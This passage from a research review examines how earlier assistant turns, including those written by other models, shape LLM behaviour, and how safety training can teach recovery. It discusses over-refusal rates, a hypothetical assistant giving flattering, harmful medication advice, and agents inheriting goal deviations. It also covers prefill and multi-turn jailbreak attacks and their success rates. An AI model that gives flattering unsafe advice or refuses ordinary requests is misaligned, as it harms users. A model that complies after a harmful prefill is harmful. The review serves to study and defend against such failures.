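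Sinha and colleagues connect the effect to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Both come from training a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, describe the same tendency in agents, which treat their own previous replies as examples to imitate. In the same situation, an agent imitates itself more when it has a longer history. Wan and colleagues used that difference to build training pairs that favour the less imitative action, and report better results across eight agent environments. On this account, five flattering replies about the tablet act as worked examples of how the assistant answers this user.

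The Qwen3 models escaped self-conditioning when they could write out private reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for solving the task, may weaken their tendency to continue whatever came before. The chat format also drops their earlier reasoning from the history, so they may approach each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without this training, writing out steps before the answer didn't remove self-conditioning, and instructions to check their answers didn't fully remove it. Deleting earlier turns reduced it.

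Bad histories can also hurt reasoning models. Laban and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and both lost about as much performance as the other models when the question came in shards. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results. To find the running total, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again from the dictionary, but in a sharded conversation it has to work out which requirements came from the user and which it made up.

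The tablet conversation is closer to the sharded kind, but it also requires the model to correct its earlier advice, which neither test covers. A model that ignored its earlier replies would avoid copying "Skip it from tonight", but it couldn't correct that advice.

### Continuing another model's conversation

If a model imitates whatever stands under the assistant label, another model's turns should steer it too. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured this for nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Model $A$ writes every assistant turn except the last, and model $B$ writes the last. If $S_{A \to B}$ is the resulting score, the effect of the handoff is

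$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{A \to B} - S_{B \to B}\right]$$

where $S_{B \to B}$ is the score on the same task when $B$ writes all the turns. The expectation averages over conversations. Doing this for every ordered pair gives a nine-by-nine grid, which they call a switch matrix, with zeros on the diagonal.

They filled in the matrix for two benchmarks, with 200 conversations from each. In CoQA, the user asks ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how well the tenth answer overlaps with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three user messages adds requirements, such as a format or a keyword, and the conversation succeeds only if the assistant satisfies all the accumulated requirements. These are four of the larger effects on Multi-IF:

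| Model that wrote the first two replies | Model that wrote the third | Success when the third model wrote everything | Success after the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% | 35.4% |

Histories written by another model often helped. On Multi-IF, 18 of the 72 handoffs between different models had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level, and 16 of those were improvements. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model on this benchmark, did better after every other model's turns than after its own. On CoQA, 16 handoffs had significant effects, of which nine were improvements and seven were losses. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each set of 72. So a history isn't harmful merely because another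 model wrote it, and a good one can make a weak model perform much better than usual.

GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain should be discounted somewhat. Khraishi and colleagues point out that the Multi-IF score also depends on how well the first model met the early requirements, so GPT-5-nano may have received credit for replies it didn't write. CoQA scores only the last answer, and its effects were all smaller than five points on a 100-point scale. Even these effects are notable, because the passage stays in the history and the last model could check every answer against it. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4.5 points after GPT-5-nano's answers. Khraishi and colleagues think the last model sometimes accepts what the earlier answers assumed, such as whom a pronoun refers to, instead of returning to the passage.

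They also tried to describe the matrix with one number for each model as a writer of histories and one for each model as a reader:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of a handoff. The prefix influence $\alpha_A$ measures how much $A$'s turns help or hurt the models that continue from them, and the suffix susceptibility $\beta_B$ measures how much $B$ gains or loses from other models' turns in general. The remainder $\epsilon_{A,B}$ is specific to the pair. In cross-validation, the first three terms together accounted for 70% of the variation between handoffs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

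Prefix influence was fairly consistent across the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation for suffix susceptibility was only about 0.2. Nine models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. All the effects for a given last model are also measured against the same baseline runs, so chance error in those runs would look like susceptibility. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model which handles foreign histories well on one kind of task will do so on another, let alone that it will handle unsafe histories well.

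### Taking over unfinished work

A model that takes over at the third turn of Multi-IF inherits two short replies, while an agent that takes over a programming job may inherit dozens of steps, including reasoning, commands and dead ends. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start repairing a software problem and another finish it. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested seven switch points, the latest at the median length of the starting model's solo runs, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with automatic tests.

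The receiving model always got the files as the first model had left them. What varied was the text that came with them, which could be the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it, or only a note that another agent had worked on the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the switch points:

| Handoff | Cheaper model alone | Files and full record | Files only | Stronger model alone |
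|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku starts, Opus finishes | 60.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Luna starts, Sol finishes | 58.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Opus starts, Haiku finishes | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 75.8 |
| Sol starts, Luna finishes | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 85.8 |

(The scores for a model working alone differ between rows because each row covers only the tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.)

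Reading the other model's record made the stronger models do worse and the cheaper models do better. Sol solved 12 percentage points more tasks when it saw only Luna's files than when it also read how Luna had produced them. In the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and giving Opus the original problem solved more tasks than letting Opus continue from the full record. It also cost less, at $0.90 per task including the discarded work, compared with $1.61. Ganz and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task, but the direction of the effect was the same in both pairs.

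Results differed on other tasks. On sharded questions, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage when it finished the conversation, even when it could see the full record. The last shard completes the question, so the model that takes the last turn is the first that can answer it properly. On difficult web searches, where earlier findings stay useful, Sol recovered 96% of its advantage after taking over from Luna.

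These comparisons can't separate authorship from quality. A weak model's record may hurt a strong one because it is unfamiliar or because it contains more mistakes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *New Model, Old Habits*. They gave agents a series of connected tasks in shopping, travel planning or web search, and changed the model about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The new model received the complete record. It generally did better than usual after taking over from a stronger model, and worse after taking over from a weaker one.

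Choi and colleagues then kept only the comparisons in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. The changes became smaller but kept their direction. Across model pairs and tasks, the correlation between the difference in strength and the change in performance was 0.93 before this restriction and 0.91 after it. Both figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the calculation subtracts the new model's usual score from both quantities. The matched comparison still shows that the number of past failures doesn't explain the whole effect. The matched histories can differ in other ways, since two successful purchases can involve very different amounts of care.

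To find out what else the new model was picking up, Choi and colleagues counted habits, such as the number of words in a product search. Let $v_X$ be the average for the model that wrote the history, $v_Y$ the average for the new model after its own history, and $v_{X \to Y}$ the average for the new model after the inherited one. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

A shift of 0 means that the second model kept its usual behavior, and a shift of 1 means that it fully adopted the first model's. If the first model used ten words per search and the second usually used four, but used eight after the handoff, the shift would be two thirds.

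In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When it continued from the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model checked its work more often when it continued from the larger model's history. Habits also passed between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which are closer in ability, so the effect isn't limited to strong models helping weak ones. The effect was weaker in web search, where long documents made up most of the history.

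Summarising the record before the handoff reduced the transfer of habits, but its effect on performance was mixed. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, its average success rose from 23.7% with the full record to 29.9% with summaries. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries reduced its success from 28.6% to 14.7%. Some of that drop may come from losing facts rather than habits, because the reasoning in the record also contained intermediate results.

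Neither team measured safety. If caution transfers as checking did, a model might give a careful sixth reply about the tablet mainly because someone else wrote the five careful replies before it. A developer who saw that reply in training would learn little about what the model does after five replies of its own. Carelessness could transfer too. Choi and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues in which agents picked up goal deviations from other models' records, which is closer to a safety failure than a badly worded product search is.

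### How an assistant comes to inherit a history

Handoffs also happen outside experiments. Khraishi and colleagues describe them as routine, though they give no figures for how often they occur, and list three common causes: upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks. The user with the tablet might ask the sixth question a week after the fifth, by which time the company has replaced the model. A router, which assigns each message to a model according to cost or difficulty, might send a medical question to a different one. Or the usual model might be unavailable, so a substitute answers.

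Users can start a handoff themselves. Ganz and colleagues note that the programming tools Kiro, Codex and Claude Code all have a command for changing the model mid-task. In the full-record condition of their experiment, the receiving model got no message about the change, and another model's reasoning and commands appeared where its own would normally be.

Even in a conversation with a single model, the history can differ from what the model wrote. Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor shorten long histories, and according to Huang and colleagues, their methods include discarding tool outputs and reasoning and summarising early turns. Developers can also rewrite the assistant's messages before sending them back to the model, and researchers use this ability to run safety tests with prefilled replies.

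One reason to edit a history is to remove a mistake so that the model won't repeat it, which the self-conditioning results seem to support. But deleting an assistant's mistake from the transcript may not undo its consequences. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with agents that fill in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues. They stopped 319 runs in which the agent had saved a wrong entry, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. Other models had written all the histories, so each run was also a handoff between models.

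In one version, the researchers added a message that named the mistake, gave the correct entry and stated that the plan was still wrong. The new model then got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative message of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the record so that the first agent appeared to have saved the correct entry, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The new model got 44% right, compared with 50% when they left the mistake visible. Both edits revealed the same correct entry, so revealing it wasn't enough to improve accuracy. One explanation is that the new model used the record to decide what remained to be done, and the falsified record marked the wrong entry as finished. Pakhomov and colleagues also can't rule out that models give more weight to a message from the user than to an earlier action of the assistant.

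A company could make the same mistake with the tablet conversation if its software replaced "Skip it from tonight" with a careful reply before a new model took over. The user would already have read the original advice and might have missed a dose, but nothing in the new model's history would prompt it to ask about that.

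## What safety training on fixed histories teaches and omits

The company in the tablet example might replace a harmful reply with a careful one, and builders of safety datasets often do the same to create training data. They take a stored conversation in which the assistant gave in, substitute a refusal for the harmful reply, and train another model to produce that refusal. This is fixed-history training, because the model changes during training while the conversations it reads stay the same. What the model learns depends on who wrote the assistant's turns and which of those turns count in the loss.

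### How the datasets came about

HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, is an early example that many developers have reused. People chatted with Anthropic's language models and chose between two replies at each turn. A developer who uses the dataset today trains a model on pairs of replies from conversations in which another company's models, from 2022 or earlier, wrote the earlier assistant turns.

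*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) introduced a safety dataset that later papers, such as *X-Boundary* (2025), call SafeMTData. One model played a hostile user, and DeepSeek's chat model answered. A judge model found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers inserted a refusal there, also written by the DeepSeek model. They built 1,680 safety examples from 600 harmful requests, added twice as much ordinary instruction data, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture.

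Three later datasets have different writers. XGuard-Train comes from *X-Teaming* (2025). *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEER-SFT, and *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MINT-Safe. The last two are for models that read images as well as text.

| Dataset | Conversations | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns | What the model learns from |
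|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | 1,680 | DeepSeek's chat model | Refusals by the same DeepSeek model |
| XGuard-Train | 30,000 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 | Refusals in place of harmful replies |
| STEER-SFT | 12,934 | Gemini-3-Pro | Every assistant turn, all by Gemini-3-Pro |
| MINT-Safe | 11,270 | A separate model in the role of "Responder" | New replies by the model in training, which a judge model scores |

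Whoever trains on the transcripts in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train decides, by choosing the loss mask, whether the turns before the refusal also count in the loss. According to *TRACE* (2026), X-Guard is a safety-trained model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 XGuard-Train conversations and 10,000 ordinary ones. The Llama model wrote none of the assistant turns in those 20,000 conversations.

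### No practice after the model's own mistakes

A model can only practise recovery if its training histories contain something to recover from. Hu and colleagues rule this out for STEER-SFT with an explicit filter. If $s_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score of reply $t$, they keep a conversation only if

$$\min_t s_t^{\text{safe}} \ge \tau_{\text{safe}}$$

and its average helpfulness also passes a threshold. A single reply below $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ removes the whole conversation, so no history in the set contains a reply that the scorer considered unsafe. Zhu and colleagues keep a dialogue only if every one of several judge models approves it. In SafeMTData, the refusal stands where the first harmful reply was, so everything before it passed the judge.

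Some conversation histories in XGuard-Train may include partial safety failures. A model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the conversation continued until a reply scored 5. Under the scoring guide, a reply that scores 4 already contains prohibited content, so any such replies remain in the histories unless the researchers replaced them too.

Those failures would still come from GPT-4o, Gemini or DeepSeek, and another model may fail in other ways. The same problem applies to training on preference pairs. *X-Boundary* pairs SafeMTData's refusals with harmful replies collected from DeepSeek's chat model. A different model trained on those pairs learns to avoid DeepSeek's harmful replies, some of which it might never have written.

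*MUSE* (2025) describes preference pairs that come closer to a model's own mistakes. The pairs come from attacked conversations and cover risky turns in the middle as well as the final harmful reply. In each pair, the worse reply is the one the attacked model gave, and the better one is the model's safer rewrite after reflecting on it. If a developer attacks the same model that it then trains, the pairs contain that model's own mistakes, and the history of a late pair can include an earlier risky reply. Once training has changed the model, though, the pairs contain an older version's mistakes.

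Several safety sets filter out the histories in which a model would need to recover. This may make models worse at recovering, but that is a conjecture. A model that has learned to judge each request on its merits could refuse the next one after a bad reply, even if it never trained on such a case. But refusing the next request is only part of recovery. After advising "Skip it from tonight", the model also has to withdraw the advice and ask about missed doses, and a set of clean conversations contains no example of either.

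Zhu and colleagues partly adapt their fixed set to the current model. The model in training writes eight replies per instruction, and the judge scores them. Turns at which the safety scores vary more get more weight, through the quantity

$$U_t = \text{Var}_t^{\text{safe}} \cdot \exp\left(-\bar{r}_t^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the variance of the eight scores and $\bar{r}_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their mean. This directs training to the stored turns where the model is inconsistent, but it can't supply a history that the set doesn't contain. It also has a gap. If all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$, exactly as for a turn where all eight are equally safe. Zhu and colleagues expect the exponential factor to take care of consistently unsafe turns, but the factor has no effect when the variance is zero. A turn that the model always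 gets wrong therefore receives the lowest possible weight.

### Learning to write the other model's turns

When the loss covers every assistant turn, training raises the probability of all of them, including turns that nobody selected as good examples. If a conversation has six assistant replies of 100 tokens each, and another model wrote the first five while the current model wrote the last, then 500 of the 600 tokens that the model learns to produce come from another model. In SafeMTData and XGuard-Train, other models wrote the refusals too, so all 600 tokens would come from other models.

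Refusals also tend to be short. If the five earlier replies have 300 tokens each and the refusal has 30, the refusal makes up about 2% of the 1,530 trained tokens, and the rest train the model to write the replies that led up to it.

The imitation follows directly from the loss, so no experiment is needed to show it. Whether it does any harm depends on the turns. In STEER-SFT, imitation is the purpose, and the filter selects replies worth imitating. In SafeMTData, each earlier reply passed the judge, although it answered a question that brought the hostile user closer to the goal. Learning to answer the early questions and refuse the last one may be right, since ordinary users ask many of the same early questions. The flattering tablet conversation is a worse case. If a safe sixth reply were added and every assistant turn were in the loss, the model would be trained to imitate five flattering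 replies along with the safe one.

Fine-tuning on SafeMTData lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.9 to 73.3, and its score on the programming test HumanEval from 58.5 to 52.4. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Training with 500 safety examples reduced the success rate of attacks from 78% to 34%. Using 1,680 examples reduced it only to 32%, while taking another two points off GSM8K and three off HumanEval, about half of the total loss on each. Imitating DeepSeek's replies could explain these losses, but the ordinary instruction data in the mixture also came from outside the model, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

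A developer can avoid the imitation by training only on the final reply. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *MTSA* that this creates a covariate shift, which they expect to make safety training generalise much less well. This is partly why they base the model's rewards on how the rest of the conversation goes. Their objection is reasonable for early turns, because a model trained only on sixth replies gets no direct practice in answering the second or third message, where it might make its first mistake.

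Including the earlier turns in the loss trains the model on earlier stages of the conversation, but the history still contains none of the model's own words. The shift between training and deployment involves both how far the conversation has progressed and who wrote it so far, and changing the loss mask addresses only the first.

### Safe behaviour that depends on a foreign history

Masking the earlier turns also has a drawback. When a model trains on another model's turns, they become more probable under its own policy. In the bound on whole conversations, this imitation reduces the per-turn deviation $e_t$ and therefore the limit on how far the histories can drift apart. The loss excludes masked turns, so they may remain unlike anything the model would write.

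The model still learns to use them as context for the final reply, so it could learn safe behaviour that depends on the author of the history. Consider two rules:

- **Rule A:** refuse harmful requests.
- **Rule B:** refuse harmful requests if the earlier assistant turns look like someone else's.

Suppose another model wrote every history in the training set, and the model being trained can always tell. Then the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the rule "refuse harmful requests if another model wrote the earlier assistant turns" produce the same replies to every example and have the same loss, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. A model that had learned the second rule would fail to refuse in ordinary use, where the earlier assistant turns are its own.

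None of the dataset studies above tests for rule B, so this mechanism is a conjecture. It requires the model to recognise foreign turns, which can be measured and may vary between models, and to use that information. There are reasons to doubt that a model would use it. Rule B is more complicated than rule A, and a chat model that already refuses harmful requests when there are no earlier assistant turns has learned something close to rule A before the multi-turn training begins. The ordinary conversations in the training mixture also come from outside the model, so a foreign history doesn't predict a refusal, and a model that refused after every foreign history would do badly on those conversations.

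The attack results are also evidence against the extreme version. An attacker testing a fine-tuned model converses with that model, so the history contains the model's own replies. SafeMTData contains only DeepSeek's replies, but training on it reduced the attack success rate on Llama from 78% to 32%. Much of what Llama learned from DeepSeek's histories must have carried over to its own. Rule B could still explain some of the remaining 32%. A researcher could test this by replaying the same user messages to the trained model, once after its own turns and once after DeepSeek's, and comparing how often it refuses.

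### Distrust of earlier turns that were right

If nearly all the histories in a training set contain a wrong reply that the final turn corrects, the model may learn to treat its earlier replies as wrong and take back good advice. For example, if the user responded to the careful tablet history with "You were wrong to worry me about this," the model might apologise and withdraw its warning.

Training results can be misleading if mistakes are more common in the training histories than in use. Suppose 90 of every 100 training histories contain a wrong earlier reply, and the model learns to retract 90% of wrong replies and 10% of right ones. It makes 81 good retractions and one bad one, so the training results look excellent. In use, perhaps only 20 in 1,000 histories contain a wrong reply, so the same model makes 18 good retractions and 98 bad ones.

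These numbers are invented, and the datasets in the table are not direct evidence for the mechanism, because their final replies mostly refuse a new request rather than contradict an earlier answer. The risk is greater in datasets that deliberately train recovery. A model can also check an earlier claim against its medical knowledge instead of distrusting its earlier turns in general, though this helps less when that knowledge is uncertain.

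Related evidence suggests that one-sided safety data can teach an overly broad rule. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion. With only refusals in the training data, the rate of unsafe replies on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training.

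In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data that were close in topic to the harmful ones but asked for factual information. On new prompts of this kind, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of the harmful versions fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. For conversation histories, the equivalent addition would be a conversation in which the assistant gives correct advice, the user objects, and the assistant stands by the advice in its final reply. The experiment used single prompts, so it supports this remedy only by analogy.

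### Replies that come from outside the model

Training on a reply written by another model can cause problems even when no conversation history precedes it. Many safety datasets take their replies from stronger models. *TRACE* gives the example of Red-Queen-Guard, for which Llama-3.1-405B wrote the safe reply in each of 11,200 multi-turn preference pairs. These pairs were then used to train the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

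López-Ávila and colleagues compared the two sources of replies on nearly identical prompts. To keep their model, Qwen3-8B, from refusing too much, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts with replies from an existing dataset. They then replaced those replies with the model's own, keeping only those that a checking model classified as non-refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 38 of 250 safe prompts (15.20%) to 13 (5.20%). With a different method of preparing the refusal data, it fell from 25.20% to 4.40%. In both cases the rate of unsafe replies rose modestly.

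This comparison concerns the replies in training, not conversation histories, and the test prompts were single messages. The source of the replies and the checking changed together, so either could have caused the improvement, as López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge. Chance also affects the results, since over-refusal differed by up to eight percentage points when they repeated some training runs with another random seed. The ten-point fall is only slightly larger than that, so the fall of nearly 21 points is more convincing.

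At each token of a stored harmless reply, the loss kept the model's next-token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy from before the safety training, rather than training the model to imitate the reply. The stored text therefore determined the contexts in which the model was trained to stay the same. If someone else wrote the reply, those contexts were partly finished sentences that the model might never have written, whereas its own replies provided contexts that it was likely to reach again. If this difference explains the result, it is a small case of covariate shift within a single reply, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

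### The case for fixed histories

A fixed set of conversations is easy to reuse. Its builders generate and check each conversation once, and any developer can then train on the set without running a user simulator. *X-Teaming* used the same data to train both a Llama and a Qwen model.

Fixed histories also make methods easier to compare. The researchers used SafeMTData to compare ordinary fine-tuning with circuit breaking, a method that acts on a model's internal representations. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time after fine-tuning and 16.5% after circuit breaking. Both models had trained on the same multi-turn conversations, so differences in the data can't explain the gap, as they might have if each model had generated its own conversations. When circuit breaking used single-turn data, attacks succeeded 28% of the time, which suggests that the stored conversations were useful even though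 DeepSeek had written the assistant's side.

A builder can also include situations that a model would rarely reach on its own. XGuard-Train starts from 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories, whether or not the model in training is likely to fail on them. Self-generated data can miss important cases. When López-Ávila and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for one refusal per harmful prompt, it failed to produce an acceptable one for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. Discarding those prompts could have removed the hardest ones. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 without a refusal.

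Training on stored dialogues can also produce most of the safety gain of a more elaborate method, at least on simple tests. Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on STEER-SFT, then added reinforcement learning on the models' own conversations. On five single-turn safety benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 48.3 to 79.9 after fine-tuning and to 81.8 after both stages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 56.2, 83.6 and 87.9. However, single-turn tests contain no earlier assistant turns, so they can't measure whether a model has trouble when the conversation includes its own earlier responses.

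For conversations, the defence of fixed histories rests on coverage. A varied enough set may already contain the kinds of history that the trained model will reach. Let $\ell(h)$ be the probability of an unsafe reply after history $h$, and let $d^{\text{data}}$ and $d^{\pi}$ be the distributions of histories in the training set and in use. Multiplying and dividing by the same term gives

$$\sum_h d^{\pi}(h)\,\ell(h) = \sum_h \frac{d^{\pi}(h)}{d^{\text{data}}(h)}\,d^{\text{data}}(h)\,\ell(h) \le C \sum_h d^{\text{data}}(h)\,\ell(h)$$

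where $C$ is the largest value of the ratio $d^{\pi}(h)/d^{\text{data}}(h)$. Suppose flattering histories make up 10% of the conversations in use but only 2% of the training set, and no other kind is as underrepresented. Then $C$ is 5, and a model that replies unsafely to 1% of the training histories will do so at most 5% of the time in use. The set doesn't have to match the model's own histories. It only has to include enough of each kind. If a kind is missing altogether, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

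Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so the argument works only for kinds of history, and only if the model behaves about as safely on its own histories as on stored ones of the same kind. Rule B would break that assumption. It is also hard to know in advance which kinds a set needs. The *X-Teaming* results for Qwen-2.5-7B, which give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, show how uneven the protection can be:

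| Training data | Attack method behind SafeMTData | Attack method behind XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 21.4 | 79.2 |
| With SafeMTData | 8.8 | 77.4 |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.2 | 40.9 |

*X-Teaming* concludes that SafeMTData overfits to one attack method. XGuard-Train is much larger and has more varied attacks, but it also helped this model mainly against the method used to generate it. The protection carried over better for the Llama model, where training on XGuard-Train reduced the success rate of SafeMTData's method from 44.0% to 18.9%. Both sets vary the user's turns far more than the assistant's. The assistant turns come from three models in XGuard-Train and one in SafeMTData, so a model that makes different mistakes may produce a kind of history that neither set includes.

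## Scripted bad turns as training for recovery

Many safety datasets leave out conversations in which the assistant has already gone wrong, so a model trained on them sees no examples of recovery. Developers can supply these examples by deliberately making the conversation history off-policy. They write a bad assistant turn, place it in the history, and train the model only on what should come next.

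### A situation the model seldom reaches

A model that behaves well gets little practice at recovering from bad turns when it trains on its own conversations. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this happens within a single reply. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model writes. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one. Human-written examples have the same gap, because people don't naturally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse.

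The model can still end up in that situation. A developer's software may edit the history, another model may hand over a conversation that has gone wrong, or the model may make a rare mistake of its own. Even an error rate of one in 100,000 conversations means 100 failures in ten million. Attackers can also create the situation deliberately by prefilling the start of the reply with words of agreement.

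Telling a model to start again seems to work poorly. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to restore a model's accuracy after a user pressed it with false claims. An instruction to reset, a reset in the system prompt and a retraction by the user each restored accuracy in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set. Asking the model to check the facts restored it in 3, and deleting or truncating the history restored it in all 14. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a more selective method, Loci. It estimates which earlier interpretations in a conversation are wrong and repairs those to preserve the useful context.

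Deleting the mistake wouldn't be enough for the tablet user, who has already read "Skip it from tonight" and needs a correction.

### A refusal after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe when it has learned little more than to open its replies with a refusal.

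If $x$ is a harmful request and $h$ a harmful reply whose first token is $h_1$, then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability that the model starts the harmful reply. The second factor can stay as high as 1, in which case the model always finishes a harmful reply that somebody else has started.

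To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply, and a refusal $r$. In one of them the assistant's text runs from the first step of a bomb recipe straight into "I cannot fulfill your request", without finishing the sentence. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

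The first term masks the harmful opening $h_{\le k}$, so it is computed only on the refusal. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$ to keep the model's ordinary behaviour from changing. In half the draws $k$ is 0, giving a normal refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 such harmful examples made it much less likely to continue a harmful reply. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the original model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The model's win rate against a fixed reference model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

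These test openings were no longer than the ones in training, so they didn't test what happens after several complete turns. The examples also teach a very simple kind of recovery. Breaking off and refusing is a reasonable way to end a bomb recipe, but it would leave the earlier advice to the tablet user uncorrected.

### Rewarding the recovered answer

Qi and colleagues supplied both the bad opening and the refusal, whereas Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, supply only the bad opening and leave the model to recover on its own. Their method, RECAP, is for models that reason privately before they answer.

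They first tested how much a bad start matters by taking the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and having the other four continue from there. On 313 harmful requests, the largest model (32 billion parameters) went from 72.2% safe replies to 35.1%. Conversely, when the smallest model continued from the largest one's reasoning, its share of safe replies rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

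RECAP then works as follows:

1. Another model writes flawed reasoning. For harmful requests, a weakly safety-trained model makes five attempts, and a safety classifier helps select an unsafe one. For harmless requests, an overcautious model writes reasoning that leads towards a needless refusal.
2. For half of the safety prompts, the developer places the first 500 words of this text at the start of the reasoning of the model in training. The other half have no prefill.
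3. The model continues each prompt 16 times, finishing the reasoning and writing a reply.
4. A reward model scores the replies, and training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely. The tokens in the prefill don't count.

For continuation $i$ with reward $R_i$, the strength and direction of the training signal come from its advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

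$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations recover and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 had recovered equally well, every advantage would be zero, and the algorithm discards prompts whose replies are uniformly good. A harmful request that the model always refuses therefore contributes nothing to training on its own. Adding flawed reasoning can make some continuations fail, which restores the differences in reward that the algorithm needs.

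Peng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to attract refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefills. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts with no flawed reasoning. The first three rows below give the percentage of safe replies, and the last gives the percentage of safe requests that the model answered helpfully:

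| Test | 8B model, ordinary training | 8B model, RECAP | 14B model, ordinary training | 14B model, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests with flawed reasoning supplied | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
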